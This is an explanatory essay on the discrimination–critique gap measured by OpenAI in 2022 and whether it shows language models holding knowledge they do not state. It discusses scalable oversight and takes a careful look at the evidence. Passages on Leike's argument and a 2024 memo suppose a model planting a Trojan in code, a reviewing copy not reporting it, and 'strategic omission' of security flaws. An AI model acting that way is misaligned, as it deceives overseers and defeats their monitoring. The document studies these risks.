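# The discrimination–critique gap as evidence of knowledge that a language model does not express

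## Judging an answer and saying what is wrong with it

The discrimination–critique gap is how much better a language model is at judging whether an answer contains a flaw than at describing the flaw. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. A user can ask whether a summary of a news story has a flaw and get a correct "yes", but then get no useful explanation of the flaw, or a description of one that isn't there. Researchers at OpenAI named and measured this gap in 2022, and interpreted it as a possible sign that their models had knowledge that was missing from the models' written critiques.

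### The tasks, and a story about Minecraft

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) studies models that work mainly on topic-based summaries. A person picks a passage (a short story, a Wikipedia article, a news item) and a topic, and the model summarizes what the passage contains on that topic.

One of their passages is a reminiscence about a quiet king who gives no orders and does what needs doing himself. The narrator used to go adventuring with him. The passage ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." Steve is the character that players control in the video game Minecraft, so the kingdom exists inside a game. Asked to summarize the story's setting, the model described a medieval kingdom with a good and active king, seen by a child who wonders why he is so different, but it did not mention the game.

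Writing that summary is generation, in which the model answers a question. Discrimination, which Saunders and colleagues call "critiqueability", is judging whether a given answer contains a flaw, without having to say which. For the Minecraft summary, the correct output is "Yes". A critique states a specific flaw in a given answer. Saunders and colleagues' critique of the summary is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." They also had the model judge critiques and rewrite answers.

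| Task | Input | Output | In the Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | question | an answer | a summary describing a medieval kingdom |
| Discrimination | question, answer | Yes or No | Yes, the summary has a flaw |
| Critique | question, answer | a flaw, in words | the summary omits that the setting is a video game |
| Judging a critique ("helpfulness") | question, answer, critique | Yes or No | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
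| Refinement | question, answer and, in one version, a critique | a new answer | the kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |

People are also better at some of these abilities than others. Saunders and colleagues point out that someone may know how to smile for a photograph but struggle to explain why another person's smile looks false. They also note that almost anyone finds it easier to criticize a bad plot than to write a good one.

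OpenAI told its labelers, the paid contractors who wrote the training examples, to keep each critique to one issue and to avoid remarks like "This answer could be better". *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the word more loosely. It defines critique ability as the capacity to identify flaws in a model's responses, which, read broadly, would also cover a bare verdict that an answer is wrong. *Critique-RL* (2025), a paper on training critic models, distinguishes "discriminability" (assessing the answer correctly) from "helpfulness" (giving useful feedback in words). The question of unexpressed knowledge only arises if judging an answer and describing its flaws are treated as separate abilities, so from here on "critique" means a description in words of a specific flaw.

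In the summarization data, an answer counted as flawed if a labeler had written at least one critique of it, and as sound otherwise. Labelers did not mark answers as flawed in a separate step. When the model answers yes or no, it therefore predicts whether a person would find something to object to.

### How a verdict and a critique come out of one model

OpenAI started from models that had already learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour that its developers want. In this case the examples were human answers, verdicts, critiques, judgements of critiques and rewrites, and one model learned all of the tasks together. Saunders and colleagues had a reason for the joint training: if the same model writes the answers and the critiques, then any mistake it "knows about" in one role should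 be available to it in the other. (The quotation marks around "know" are theirs, and they keep them up through most of the paper.)

The model gives its verdict and its critique in response to the same prompt. The prompt contains the passage, the question and the answer, followed by a fixed question about whether there are any critiques of the answer and a request for one if there are. The model's next token is "Yes" or "No", and the critique follows only after a "Yes", so the model gives its verdict before it writes any explanation.

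The researchers did not have to let the model pick "Yes" or "No" and record the choice. They could look at the probabilities behind it and compute a verdict score:

Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over tokens that would make no sense there. The score is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. Dividing by the sum of the "Yes" and "No" probabilities excludes the other tokens and gives a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the model favors neither answer. The score is more informative than a recorded "Yes" because it distinguishes a nearly even split from near certainty, so researchers can use it to rank answers from most to least suspect.

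Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The model calculates Pr[Yes] from the last of these hidden states, so fine-tuning on verdicts amounts to training it to turn whatever its hidden states contain about the answer into one number.

The verdict score comes from a formula, but the model has to write a critique one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Above zero, the same request can produce a different critique each time. For the critique task, Saunders and colleagues put the "Yes" into the text themselves, so the model produced a critique even of a perfect answer. The presence of a critique is therefore not evidence of a flaw. Someone has to judge whether the critique is right, and the model can also attempt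 this, with a helpfulness score that uses the same formula as the verdict score.

In one of the paper's random samples, the model gave a single verdict on a summary but five different critiques, some of them nonsense. The question is why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a narrower view of human rights, and the model's summary contains the phrase "foremost principals". The verdict score was 0.510, barely on the side of "flawed". The researchers drew eight critiques and dropped the duplicates, which left five, all about the misspelled word. The suggestion to change it to "principles" got a helpfulness score of 0.704, and a labeler accepted it. Another critique, which proposed adding an "l", scored 0.127, and the labeler rejected it.

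Saunders and colleagues compared the discriminator's score, which is a number, with the model's critiques, which are text, by using each to choose between answers. They used best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one that a chosen judge scores highest. With N = 2, the model writes two summaries of the Minecraft story, and the discriminator keeps the one it rates less likely to be flawed. A person who reads one critique of each summary can also choose between them, by dropping the summary with the more serious valid complaint against it. The quality of the selected answers then measures how useful the scores and the critiques are.

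### Why a person needs more than a score

Critiques matter because of how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. They may miss errors in a long program or a technical essay, and training then rewards answers that only look right.

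Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the two standard definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which moved the emphasis from scarce human time to insufficient human ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, sets a demanding target for what it calls "amplified oversight". A person's feedback on an output should be as good as if that person understood all of the system's reasons for producing it.

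If a model reports only a score, such as 0.93 for "flawed", a reviewer who cannot find the flaw can only decide whether to trust the number. If the model names the flaw, the reviewer can check it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticize code. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT attached a comment to that code, warning that a directory with a similar name would get past the check. A programmer can confirm this in seconds, because "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" starts with "/safedir" but is outside that directory. Without the comment, the same programmer might have read the line several times and missed the problem.

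McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models also report bugs that do not exist, and that these can lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. But even a false critique makes a claim that someone can test against the code.

Saunders and colleagues use a thought experiment, which they label highly speculative, to argue that critiques can help even when models could be trained directly on an accurate discriminator's scores. In it, some code has a common security hole that no programmer has noticed yet. People will label that code as safe, and a discriminator that learns from their labels will tend to do the same. A critic learns what sort of complaint people can verify, so it may describe the hole, and people can then see that it is real. Relying on scores also carries a second risk. If the labels contain systematic errors, the discriminator may come to prefer misleading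 answers, and choosing answers by its scores will then select for them.

They also put the case for critiques in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the amount of computation they need. A person stands in for a computer with limited time and the model for one without limits. If people have to demonstrate the right answer, training reaches only the problems that they can solve themselves (the class P). If they only have to check answers, it reaches problems whose solutions are quick to verify (NP), which most computer scientists believe to be a larger class. If they only have to check critiques, it goes a level further, to problems of the form

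there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, the person does not find C valid.

In this formula, the person only looks at one C at a time and decides whether it holds. The model does the hard part, searching for the C that would disqualify a bad answer. So a bad answer passes whenever the model fails to produce that C, even if the model's own verdict score for the answer is close to 1. Saunders and colleagues argue in their introduction that, in practice, models will not be effective assistants if they produce outputs they "know" to be flawed and cannot explain the flaws to the people evaluating them.

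### The claim of 2022

The discussion started with a sentence in the abstract of the paper by Saunders and colleagues. They conclude from their measurements that language models, including large ones, "may still have relevant knowledge they cannot or do not articulate" when they write critiques. They write only that the measurements "suggest" that models "may" have this knowledge, and they leave open whether the models are unable to articulate it or just don't.

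The claim is worded more firmly outside the abstract. The paper's list of contributions drops the "may" and the "cannot", and says the measurements imply that larger models have relevant knowledge "they don't articulate as critiques". OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes the result as "indicating" that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". The abstract's version is the best one to use because it claims the least. The name of the gap also varies. The paper uses "CD gap", while Jan Leike, one of its authors, later used "DC gap" in the essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Both names refer to the same quantity, which is positive when discrimination is better than critique.

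A model that detects a flaw without describing it may be unable to describe it, or may be able to but write something else. Saunders and colleagues illustrate inability with cats and dogs, which people can tell apart at a glance, though they would struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. A model might detect flaws in the same way, from patterns it has no words for, and it would then have to learn something new before any rephrasing of the request could produce a critique. Saunders and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach and suggest that it may be a core difficulty in aligning AI systems with what people want. If the model is already able to write the critique, a better prompt or a different incentive might be enough to get it.

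Suppose a model gives the Minecraft summary a verdict score of 0.9, then writes in its critique that the summary is too short. Those two outputs don't show whether the model couldn't put the problem into words or could have written "this is a video game" and didn't.

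## The argument from a gap to hidden knowledge

One unhelpful critique next to a confident verdict could be an accident. The claim of 2022 rests on a pattern across many answers, in which a model's verdicts are right more often than its critiques. Getting from that pattern to hidden knowledge takes four premises:

1. The model reliably separates flawed answers from sound ones.
2. It does so because it represents the flaw, and not because it picks up on something that merely accompanies flaws.
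3. The critique task gave the model a fair chance to state the flaw.
4. If the model had stated the flaw correctly, whoever scored the critiques would have counted it.

Conclusion: the model knows of flaws that its critiques omit.

### What each premise requires

A high rate of correct "Yes" verdicts isn't enough to support premise 1. Labelers found something to criticize in more than 85% of the answers from the weakest models that Saunders and colleagues tested, and in a little under 70% of those from the best. A program that always printed "Yes" would therefore be right about most of these answers. Supporting the premise requires measuring how often the model flags sound answers as well as flawed ones.

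Premise 2 fails if the model has found a shortcut. Saunders and colleagues describe one that could exist in their data. A discriminator might recognize from the writing style which labeler wrote an answer, and guess that this labeler's answers tend to have flaws. It would then get many verdicts right without having any critique, and the missing critiques would not be evidence of hidden knowledge about the flaws.

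Planted flaws raise a similar problem. In a workshop talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike recommended them for testing oversight methods. A listener objected that a judge might only be detecting that someone had edited the text, whether or not the edit did any damage. Leike agreed that spurious correlations could be hard to remove and said it was an open question how much they would matter in practice. He added that if an AI system plants the flaws, an AI assistant may recognize the text as the kind an AI writes when asked to plant flaws. One check would be to show the model harmless edits as well. If it flags those as often as the harmful ones, it is responding to the editing.

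Premise 3 is partly about how many critiques the model gets to write. A model allowed only one may point out a misspelling when the summary has a much worse problem. Saunders and colleagues tested two versions in which the model wrote eight critiques of each answer. In one, a person saw only the critique with the highest helpfulness score. In the other, the person saw all eight. Choosing between answers worked better with the best of eight critiques than with a single critique, and better still with all eight, though it seemed to fall short of the discriminator even then. Part of a gap measured on single critiques therefore comes from allowing only one attempt.

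As for premise 4, people had to decide whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was. When labelers in the 2022 project ranked critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time, so one labeler could accept a correct critique that another would reject. Scoring errors can also make a gap look too small. If the discriminator flags a summary for an invented fact and a labeler accepts a critique about a clumsy sentence, the critique counts as naming a flaw even though it doesn't mention the invented fact.

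### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that the model's hidden states differ between flawed and sound answers, and that the model can use this difference to give a verdict. A stronger reading is that the model knows what the flaw is. The strongest is that it knows what the flaw is and could state it, but leaves it out.

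An arithmetic example shows how much the first two readings differ. Besides summarization, Saunders and colleagues used a task in which the model checked additions, and a critique had to give a wrong digit and its correct value. An invented example is 412 + 305 = 727. An old way to check a sum is to add the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. The number 412 gives 7 and 305 gives 8, which add to 15, and 15 gives 6. The proposed answer, 727, gives 16 and then 7. Since 6 and 7 differ, the sum is wrong.

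The check is sound, and it doesn't depend on anything like writing style, but it doesn't show that the mistake is in the tens digit, which should be 1. A model that had learned only this check would be an excellent discriminator, but it could write nothing in a critique beyond "the sum is wrong". Premise 2 therefore has to say that the model represents the flaw itself. If the model represents only that there is a flaw somewhere, that supports only the weakest reading.

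Concluding that a model is withholding knowledge requires a further premise about why the model doesn't express it. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) distinguished two problems that can look alike from outside. Under-elicitation means the model isn't using all of its ability on the task, perhaps because its training never required it to. Deception means the model lies about what it is doing or works against the people overseeing it. A critique that fails to mention a flaw could result from either problem.

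The first of *two memos from 2024* by a former OpenAI employee defines "strategic omission" in a way that would help to tell them apart. The definition covers knowledge that would significantly affect whether people stay in control of AI systems, such as a severe security hole in an AI company's servers. The omission is strategic if the model leaves the knowledge out because of its importance and would otherwise have answered. Such a model still answers similar questions where less is at stake. For example, it might describe an equally severe security hole that people already know about, since it couldn't expect to exploit that one.

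The memo is about future systems, and its author thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 had knowledge of this kind. The definition is still useful for ordinary critiques because it makes "withholds" a claim about what the model would do in a different situation. Suppose a model flags a bug but doesn't describe it. To show that it is withholding, researchers would need a comparable bug that the model does describe, and evidence that the consequences of reporting the bugs explain the difference. If the model can't describe bugs of that sort under any conditions, inability is the better explanation. A discrimination–critique gap measured under one set of conditions doesn't include this comparison.

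### Leike's argument about large and small gaps

Leike gave a fuller version of the argument in 2023, when he was co-leading a new OpenAI team working to align AI systems much smarter than people. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he drew conclusions from both small and large gaps.

In the measurement he had in mind, someone takes a model's response to a task, such as a piece of code, and adds a subtle bug. The original can have flaws, as long as the altered version is worse. Researchers then fine-tune the model to tell altered versions from originals, and its accuracy is the discrimination figure. They also ask the model, or a version trained on human feedback, to write a critique of the altered code, and count how often it mentions the bug. The gap is the difference between the two figures.

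Planting the flaw makes premise 4 easier to satisfy, since the researchers know what a correct critique has to mention. But a true complaint about some other part of the code then counts as a miss. The planted bugs also may not resemble the ones that models produce on their own. In his 2024 talk, Leike said that the choice of planted flaws matters a lot and that natural-looking ones are hard to make.

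Leike called a large gap "very worrying". It would mean that the model "can smell or knows about" many problems that it doesn't mention when people ask it for a critique. People who rely on those critiques would miss those problems. In his view, either the method of oversight is badly flawed or the assistant is "not very aligned", meaning that it isn't trying very hard to help.

The practical part of this worry remains even if the argument for hidden knowledge fails. If the discriminator gets its results by recognizing careless labelers, the critic has no hidden knowledge, but it still misses real flaws, and reviewers still don't learn about them. But Leike's second diagnosis, that the model isn't trying, also requires that the model be able to do better, which the gap alone doesn't establish.

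Leike called a small gap "somewhat reassuring", on the grounds that if the model knew about a problem, it would tell people. His example is a Trojan, which is code that looks harmless but does something harmful when it runs. Suppose a model hides a Trojan in software it is writing, and a second copy of the model reviews the code. The second copy has the same abilities, so it should be able to recognize what the first one did. If tests have shown that the model's critiques mention nearly all the flaws it can detect, the second copy would presumably report the Trojan. Leike's reasoning relies on the assumption that fine-tuning a discriminator extracts whatever the model knows, but Filan worried that the discriminator might learn to find only things that seem like flaws to people.

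The step from the first copy to the second needs the most support. The copy that planted the Trojan knows where it is because it chose the place. The reviewing copy sees only the finished code, so it has to find the Trojan, and having the same abilities doesn't guarantee that it can. Leike included a condition for this in his 2024 talk, where he argued that a monitor of similar size would catch any bad behavior by a model if the monitor's abilities are fully in use and the behavior is easier to detect than to produce.

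That condition doesn't always hold, and Leike gives counterexamples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. It's easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very difficult to tell from the encrypted data what it shows. Someone can also plant a backdoor in a machine learning model by controlling only the randomness used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will miss an important flaw in the training code. Leike warns more generally that material built to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary material. If the reviewing copy can't detect the Trojan, it fails as both a discriminator and a critic, so the gap on such cases is zero. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if discrimination is also good on the kind of flaw that people fear.

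The second copy also might not report what it finds. Leike says that it "presumably" would. Tests with ordinary planted bugs show how the model behaves when it has no particular reason to keep quiet. A model with a reason to hide Trojans could describe every one of those bugs and omit the Trojans, which would be strategic omission as the memo defines it, and the gap in the tests would still be small.

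It's also unclear what counts as a large gap. In that essay, Leike calls the gap from the 2022 paper "surprisingly small" and reports that OpenAI had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem, both in toy tasks and in a code dataset built for the purpose. He takes this as a sign that models are quite good at telling people what is wrong with their work, but he still finds it worrying that the gap didn't shrink in larger models. In its announcement, OpenAI had interpreted the same measurements as a sign of hidden knowledge. Both interpretations could be right if a few such problems exist, but then it matters how many there are, and we can't tell that from the size of the gap.

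### Counting the flaws that go unnamed

In an invented example, a model is given 100 flawed answers. It calls 80 of them flawed and writes a correct critique of 55. The gap is 25 percentage points, but this doesn't by itself show that the model detected 25 flaws that it didn't name.

That would be right if the model had detected every flaw it named, but it may not have. Saunders and colleagues had their model write a critique whatever its verdict, so a correct critique could follow an answer the model had scored as probably sound. They also suggest that writing a critique can help a model judge the answer, much as working through a problem in writing does. So some of the 55 flaws the model named may be among the 20 it missed in its verdicts.

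If all 20 missed flaws have correct critiques, only 35 of the 55 correct critiques are left for the 80 detected flaws, so the model has detected 45 flaws without naming them. The averages are the same as before. The table gives both extremes for this model and for one that detects 55 flaws and names 55.

| Invented case | Detected and named | Detected, not named | Named, not detected | Neither | Gap |
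|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 detected, 55 named, most overlap | 55 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| 80 detected, 55 named, least overlap | 35 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| 55 detected, 55 named, most overlap | 55 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 55 detected, 55 named, least overlap | 10 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if a model detects D out of n flaws and names C of them, the number that it detects without naming lies between

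max(0, D − C) and min(D, n − C).

For the first model, this gives 25 to 45 flaws that were detected but not named. If detecting a flaw and naming it were statistically unrelated, the figure would be 36, because the model would fail to name 45% of the 80 flaws it detected. For the second model the range is 0 to 45, so a gap of zero is compatible with nearly half of the flaws being detected but not named. This is possible because the gap is the number of flaws detected but not named minus the number named but not detected, which is zero whenever the two numbers are equal, however large they are.

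The figure of 80 also needs a correction, because some of those verdicts may be lucky guesses. Suppose that the model also looks at sound answers and wrongly flags 10% of them. One simple way to account for guessing is to assume that the model truly recognizes a share p of the flawed answers, and flags the rest at the same 10% rate as it flags sound ones. Then

0.80 = p + 0.10 × (1 − p), so p = (0.80 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.78.

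The model recognizes about 78 of the flaws and gets the other two by chance, which barely changes the result. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, the corrected proportion would be (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60, or 60 flaws, and the gap would fall from 25 points to 5.

The correction is rough because it treats detection as all or nothing, and a verdict score such as 0.51 doesn't fit either category well. It also assumes that the answers labeled sound have no flaws. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries, and labelers who could see model-written critiques found them in 78%. Some of the answers that labelers pass as sound therefore probably have flaws, and a verdict that looks like a false alarm may be correct. A critique can also be right by luck. "The summary leaves out a detail" is true of many summaries, and a critic that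 wrote it every time would sometimes get credit.

Two averages can't settle any of this, even after the correction for guessing. The argument needs results for each answer: the verdict score, the critiques, and a judgement of whether any critique describes the flaw. Researchers could then count and examine the flaws that the model detects but doesn't name. An answer with a verdict score close to 1 and eight critiques that all miss the flaw would be a good candidate for knowledge that the model doesn't express, unlike an answer with a score of 0.51 and a single failed critique.

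## The gaps measured at OpenAI in 2022

Saunders and colleagues measured how much a model's answers improved when its verdicts, or its critiques, were used to choose which of two answers to keep. They didn't count detected and named flaws answer by answer. Their models resembled GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and are long out of date. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training models to compare answers, the much newer GPT-5.5 grades critiques by other models, a job that OpenAI gave to paid labelers in 2022. The old results still matter because the claim about unexpressed knowledge is based on them.

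### One realistic task and four artificial ones

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five models of increasing ability. The models had learned from different collections of text, so their sizes weren't a fair basis for comparison. The researchers ranked them instead by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the human-written examples after fine-tuning. In their paper, a model of larger "scale" is one with a lower loss.

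For topic-based summarization, all five models learned from the same data, covering more than 2,000 passages. The training set had 31,279 verdicts and 15,277 critiques, or about twice as many examples of judging answers as of describing flaws. Each model learned both tasks, so a gap can't come from using a larger model to judge than to critique.

Nobody can look up the correct summary of a story, so the researchers added four "synthetic" tasks in which a hand-coded program (the "oracle") checks whether an answer is right and whether a critique is valid.

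- Addition: the model adds two six-digit numbers. In the paper's example, 505579 + 900050, the answer starts with 15 instead of 14, and the critique points out that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.
- 3-SAT: the model gets a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each, and has to set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one true term. The clause "not g, or f, or a" fails if g is true while f and a are false. A critique names a clause that fails.
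- Alphabetizing: the model sorts a list of words. A critique names a missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order, such as "evolve" before "estimate".
- RACE: the model answers several multiple-choice questions about one passage, from a collection of reading-comprehension exams. A critique names a question with a wrong answer and gives the right option.

For each synthetic task, the models first trained on 100,000 problems with correct solutions. The researchers then added 100,000 judgments of whether an answer was correct, half of them about wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. The answers came from the models themselves, so each model trained on a different mix of errors.

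### Putting three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to produce verdicts, critiques and summaries by measuring the quality of the answers each ability leads to. They needed a common measure because verdicts are numbers, critiques are sentences and summaries are paragraphs.

1. For generation, the model writes one answer. Its average quality is the baseline.
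2. For discrimination, the model writes two answers to the same question and keeps the one with the lower verdict score.
3. For critique, the model writes two answers and one critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and keeps the answer with the less severe problem. An invalid critique counts as the least severe.

The discrimination–critique gap is the quality of the answers kept in step 2 minus the quality of those kept in step 3. In the synthetic tasks, the oracle replaces the person, but it only decides whether a critique is valid.

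The researchers had the discriminator choose between two answers to the same question instead of counting its correct verdicts. The weaker models' answers contained flaws much more often, so the same accuracy would mean different things for different models. A discriminator could also score well by recognizing difficult questions, where most answers are bad, without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Comparing two answers to the same question removes that advantage.

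Labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7, noted whether they could find any flaw, and compared them with other summaries. The win rate from these comparisons is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. Choosing at random gives a win rate of 50%, and even a perfect chooser gets only 75%.

The reason is that the kept answer sometimes competes with itself. Saunders and colleagues give the maximum as 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of answers to choose from, and this formula fits a rival drawn from those same N answers. With N = 2, the rival is the worse answer half of the time, and the perfect chooser wins. In the other half, the rival is the very answer that the chooser kept, and the result is a tie:

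½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

The maximum would be lower still if the better of two answers were compared with a fresh third answer. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so the better of the first two wins two times out of three. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the general result that the best of n answers beats a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1).

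The narrow range of win rates makes gaps look smaller than they are. If a chooser picks the better of two answers with probability q, its win rate is ¼ + q/2, ignoring ties between different answers. A win rate of 60% then means it picks correctly 70% of the time, and 57% means 64%, so a gap of three points in win rate is a gap of six points in how often it picks correctly.

### Where critiques fell behind, and where they didn't

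Choosing by verdict score or by critique generally gave better answers than taking the model's first answer, except when the model couldn't do the task at all. Saunders and colleagues found that choosing by verdict worked better than choosing by critique (a positive gap) for summarization and 3-SAT. The gap was negative for addition and RACE, and their appendix reports the same for alphabetizing. They attribute the negative gaps to the oracle, which checks the critiques but not the discriminator's verdicts.

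In every synthetic task, the models had twice as many verdicts as critiques to learn from, yet the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The imbalance in training data therefore can't fully explain the positive gaps.

The gap on 3-SAT is useful evidence because a program checks whether a critique names a failing clause, so careless labelers can't have produced the gap. It's still weak evidence that the model knew which clause failed. Values that make more of the individual terms true are more likely to satisfy every clause, so a discriminator could judge them by how many terms they make true, without locating a failure.

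In summarization, discrimination and critique both improved across the five models, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Saunders and colleagues plot these results with error bars of one standard deviation, which is a fairly loose standard. They saw no trend, but with only five models they could easily have missed a gap that was shrinking slowly.

For most of the synthetic tasks, the gap may have shrunk in larger models, but it grew for RACE, where the critiques were already close to the limit set by the oracle.

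A shrinking gap in these tasks is hard to interpret, because the choice between two answers only matters when one is right and the other wrong. Suppose that choosing by verdict gives the right answer in 90% of such mixed pairs, and choosing by critique in 80%. If the model gets half of the problems right, half of the pairs are mixed, and choosing by verdict gives five percentage points more correct answers than choosing by critique. If a larger model gets 90% of the problems right, only 18% of the pairs are mixed, and the difference falls to 1.8 points. In this invented example, the gap shrinks to about a third of its size even though both methods are as accurate on mixed pairs as before.

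### More critiques and more answers

The table compares the main measurement on summaries, which allowed one critique per summary, with the two versions that gave the model eight attempts. It also includes two versions in which the model's own helpfulness score replaced the person's rating.

| Critiques of each summary | What decides between the summaries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a person's severity rating | worse than the verdict score |
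| 8, with only the most helpful shown | a person's severity rating | better than with 1 critique |
| 8, all shown | a person's rating of the worst valid flaw | better again, but apparently still short of the verdict score |
| 1 | the model's helpfulness score | about as good as a person rating 1 critique |
| 8, with the most helpful used | the model's helpfulness score | no clear gain, except perhaps in large models |

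A shortfall remains with eight critiques, but this doesn't show whether it would remain with eighty attempts or a different prompt. Eight attempts at similar settings may all produce the same complaint in different words.

The researchers also increased the number of summaries to choose from. Choosing by critique worked better with four summaries than with two. It may have worked worse with eight than with four, but the results were noisy. A bad summary isn't rejected if the model's critique of it is invalid, and this is more likely to happen when there are more summaries. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their critique models "do not make for robust discriminators". The benefit of having more summaries seemed to grow slightly with model scale when the researchers chose by verdict score, but not when they chose by critique. If that difference is real, the gap may widen with model scale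 when there are more than two summaries, even though it is steady with two.

Rewriting tests whether a model can use what it knows about a flaw without describing the flaw. Larger models could improve their summaries, while small ones had little or no success. Rewriting in response to a critique seemed to work better than rewriting directly, but only if the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one with the best helpfulness score. Writing eight direct rewrites and keeping the one with the best verdict score worked at least as well, and possibly better. So the models could often fix a summary without first stating what was wrong with it. This is consistent with unexpressed knowledge, but a rewrite can also be better just because it has more detail.

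### Ten summaries, one at a time

The paper's appendix contains ten randomly chosen summaries by the largest model. Each is accompanied by the model's verdict score, up to eight different critiques, and a labeler's decision on every critique. The Pompeo summary with the misspelled "principals" is one of the ten.

| Subject of the summary | Verdict score | Critiques | Critiques the labeler accepted |
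|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic violence statistics (the model wrote "No answer") | 0.921 | 8 | 7 |
| Tension between a couple after an accident | 0.879 | 8 | 2 |
| Measures against the coronavirus | 0.878 | 8 | 6 |
| History of St Mark's Church | 0.601 | 8 | 7 |
| Mike Pompeo on human rights | 0.510 | 5 | 3 |
| Noël Oakeshott's family | 0.480 | 8 | 6 |
| Trump's Juneteenth message | 0.410 | 8 | 4 |
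| A world with an eighth day | 0.364 | 6 | 2 |
| How a character died | 0.248 | 8 | 2 |
| Accompaniment for Bach's motets | 0.178 | 3 | 0 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "flawed", the model flagged five summaries and wrote at least one acceptable critique of each. It also wrote acceptable critiques of four summaries that it didn't flag. None of the ten summaries had a flaw that the model detected but couldn't name in several attempts.

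The model was fairly confident that the summary about the couple had a flaw, but the labeler accepted only two of its eight critiques. If the model had made a single attempt, equivalent to picking one of the eight at random, the critique would be invalid three times out of four, and the summary would then look like an example of hidden knowledge.

Ten summaries are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Acceptance is also a lenient test, because a valid critique may be unrelated to whatever raised the verdict score. The labels themselves are questionable. For the story about the eighth day, the labeler accepted "The answer could mention the Transitioners" and rejected "The answer should mention the Transitioners". Perhaps the labeler thought the detail was optional, but the two critiques identify the same omission.

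### Honest and misleading pairs

In one test, Saunders and colleagues used known flaws. They had labelers write an honest summary and a misleading one in answer to the same question. The misleading summary was supposed to contain a serious error that takes readers a long time to find. The largest model then had to tell which summary was honest.

One method used the verdict score to pick the summary that seemed less likely to be flawed. The other had the model write N critiques of each summary and used the highest helpfulness score among them to measure how bad the summary was. Increasing N improved the second method, but it never did as well as the first. Its accuracy seemed to level off at a lower value, so more critiques of the same kind probably wouldn't have closed the difference.

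This test has a firmer basis than the main measurement because the flaws were known from the start. The same labeler also wrote both summaries in each pair, so the discriminator couldn't succeed by recognizing a careless writer.

The method has a different weakness, shown by one of the paper's sample pairs. In the honest summary, Israeli soldiers came to take a girl's father in the winter of 1990. In the misleading one, they came for her mother. The model's critique of the misleading summary correctly pointed out that it was the father, and got a helpfulness score of 0.74. Its critique of the honest summary, which suggested mentioning that the girl ran upstairs to get her father's gloves, scored 0.77. If those were the top critiques, the method would reject the honest summary, even though the model had correctly described the planted error.

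Labelers who used these two critiques called the wrong parent a "critical" flaw and the missing gloves a "medium" one. The helpfulness score doesn't measure severity. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the score might favor nit-picking, and expected a model trained to predict severity to do better. The lower ceiling may therefore come from a poor way of comparing critiques, and it doesn't show that the critiques failed to mention the misleading errors.

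### Unreliable labelers, imitation and an easy task

Saunders and colleagues list the lack of ground truth as the first limitation of their work, and their experiments show how serious it is. Labelers looking for flaws in misleading summaries found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with eight model-written critiques. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the labelers' critiques valid in both conditions (73% without help and 71% with it), so labelers didn't find more flaws just by accepting anything the model suggested. But even with help, they missed more than half of the intended flaws, and people from the same pool supplied the ratings behind the main summarization results.

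Random mistakes by labelers would make the gap look smaller, because they push every win rate toward 50%. Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem, because the discriminator learned from labelers' verdicts and labelers then rated the summaries it chose. If labelers share a habit, such as overlooking a certain kind of error or disliking short summaries, the discriminator can learn the habit and get credit for it. Some of its advantage over critiques could then come from predicting labelers' tastes. It isn't even clear that a flawless summary exists, since readers disagree about which details belong in one.

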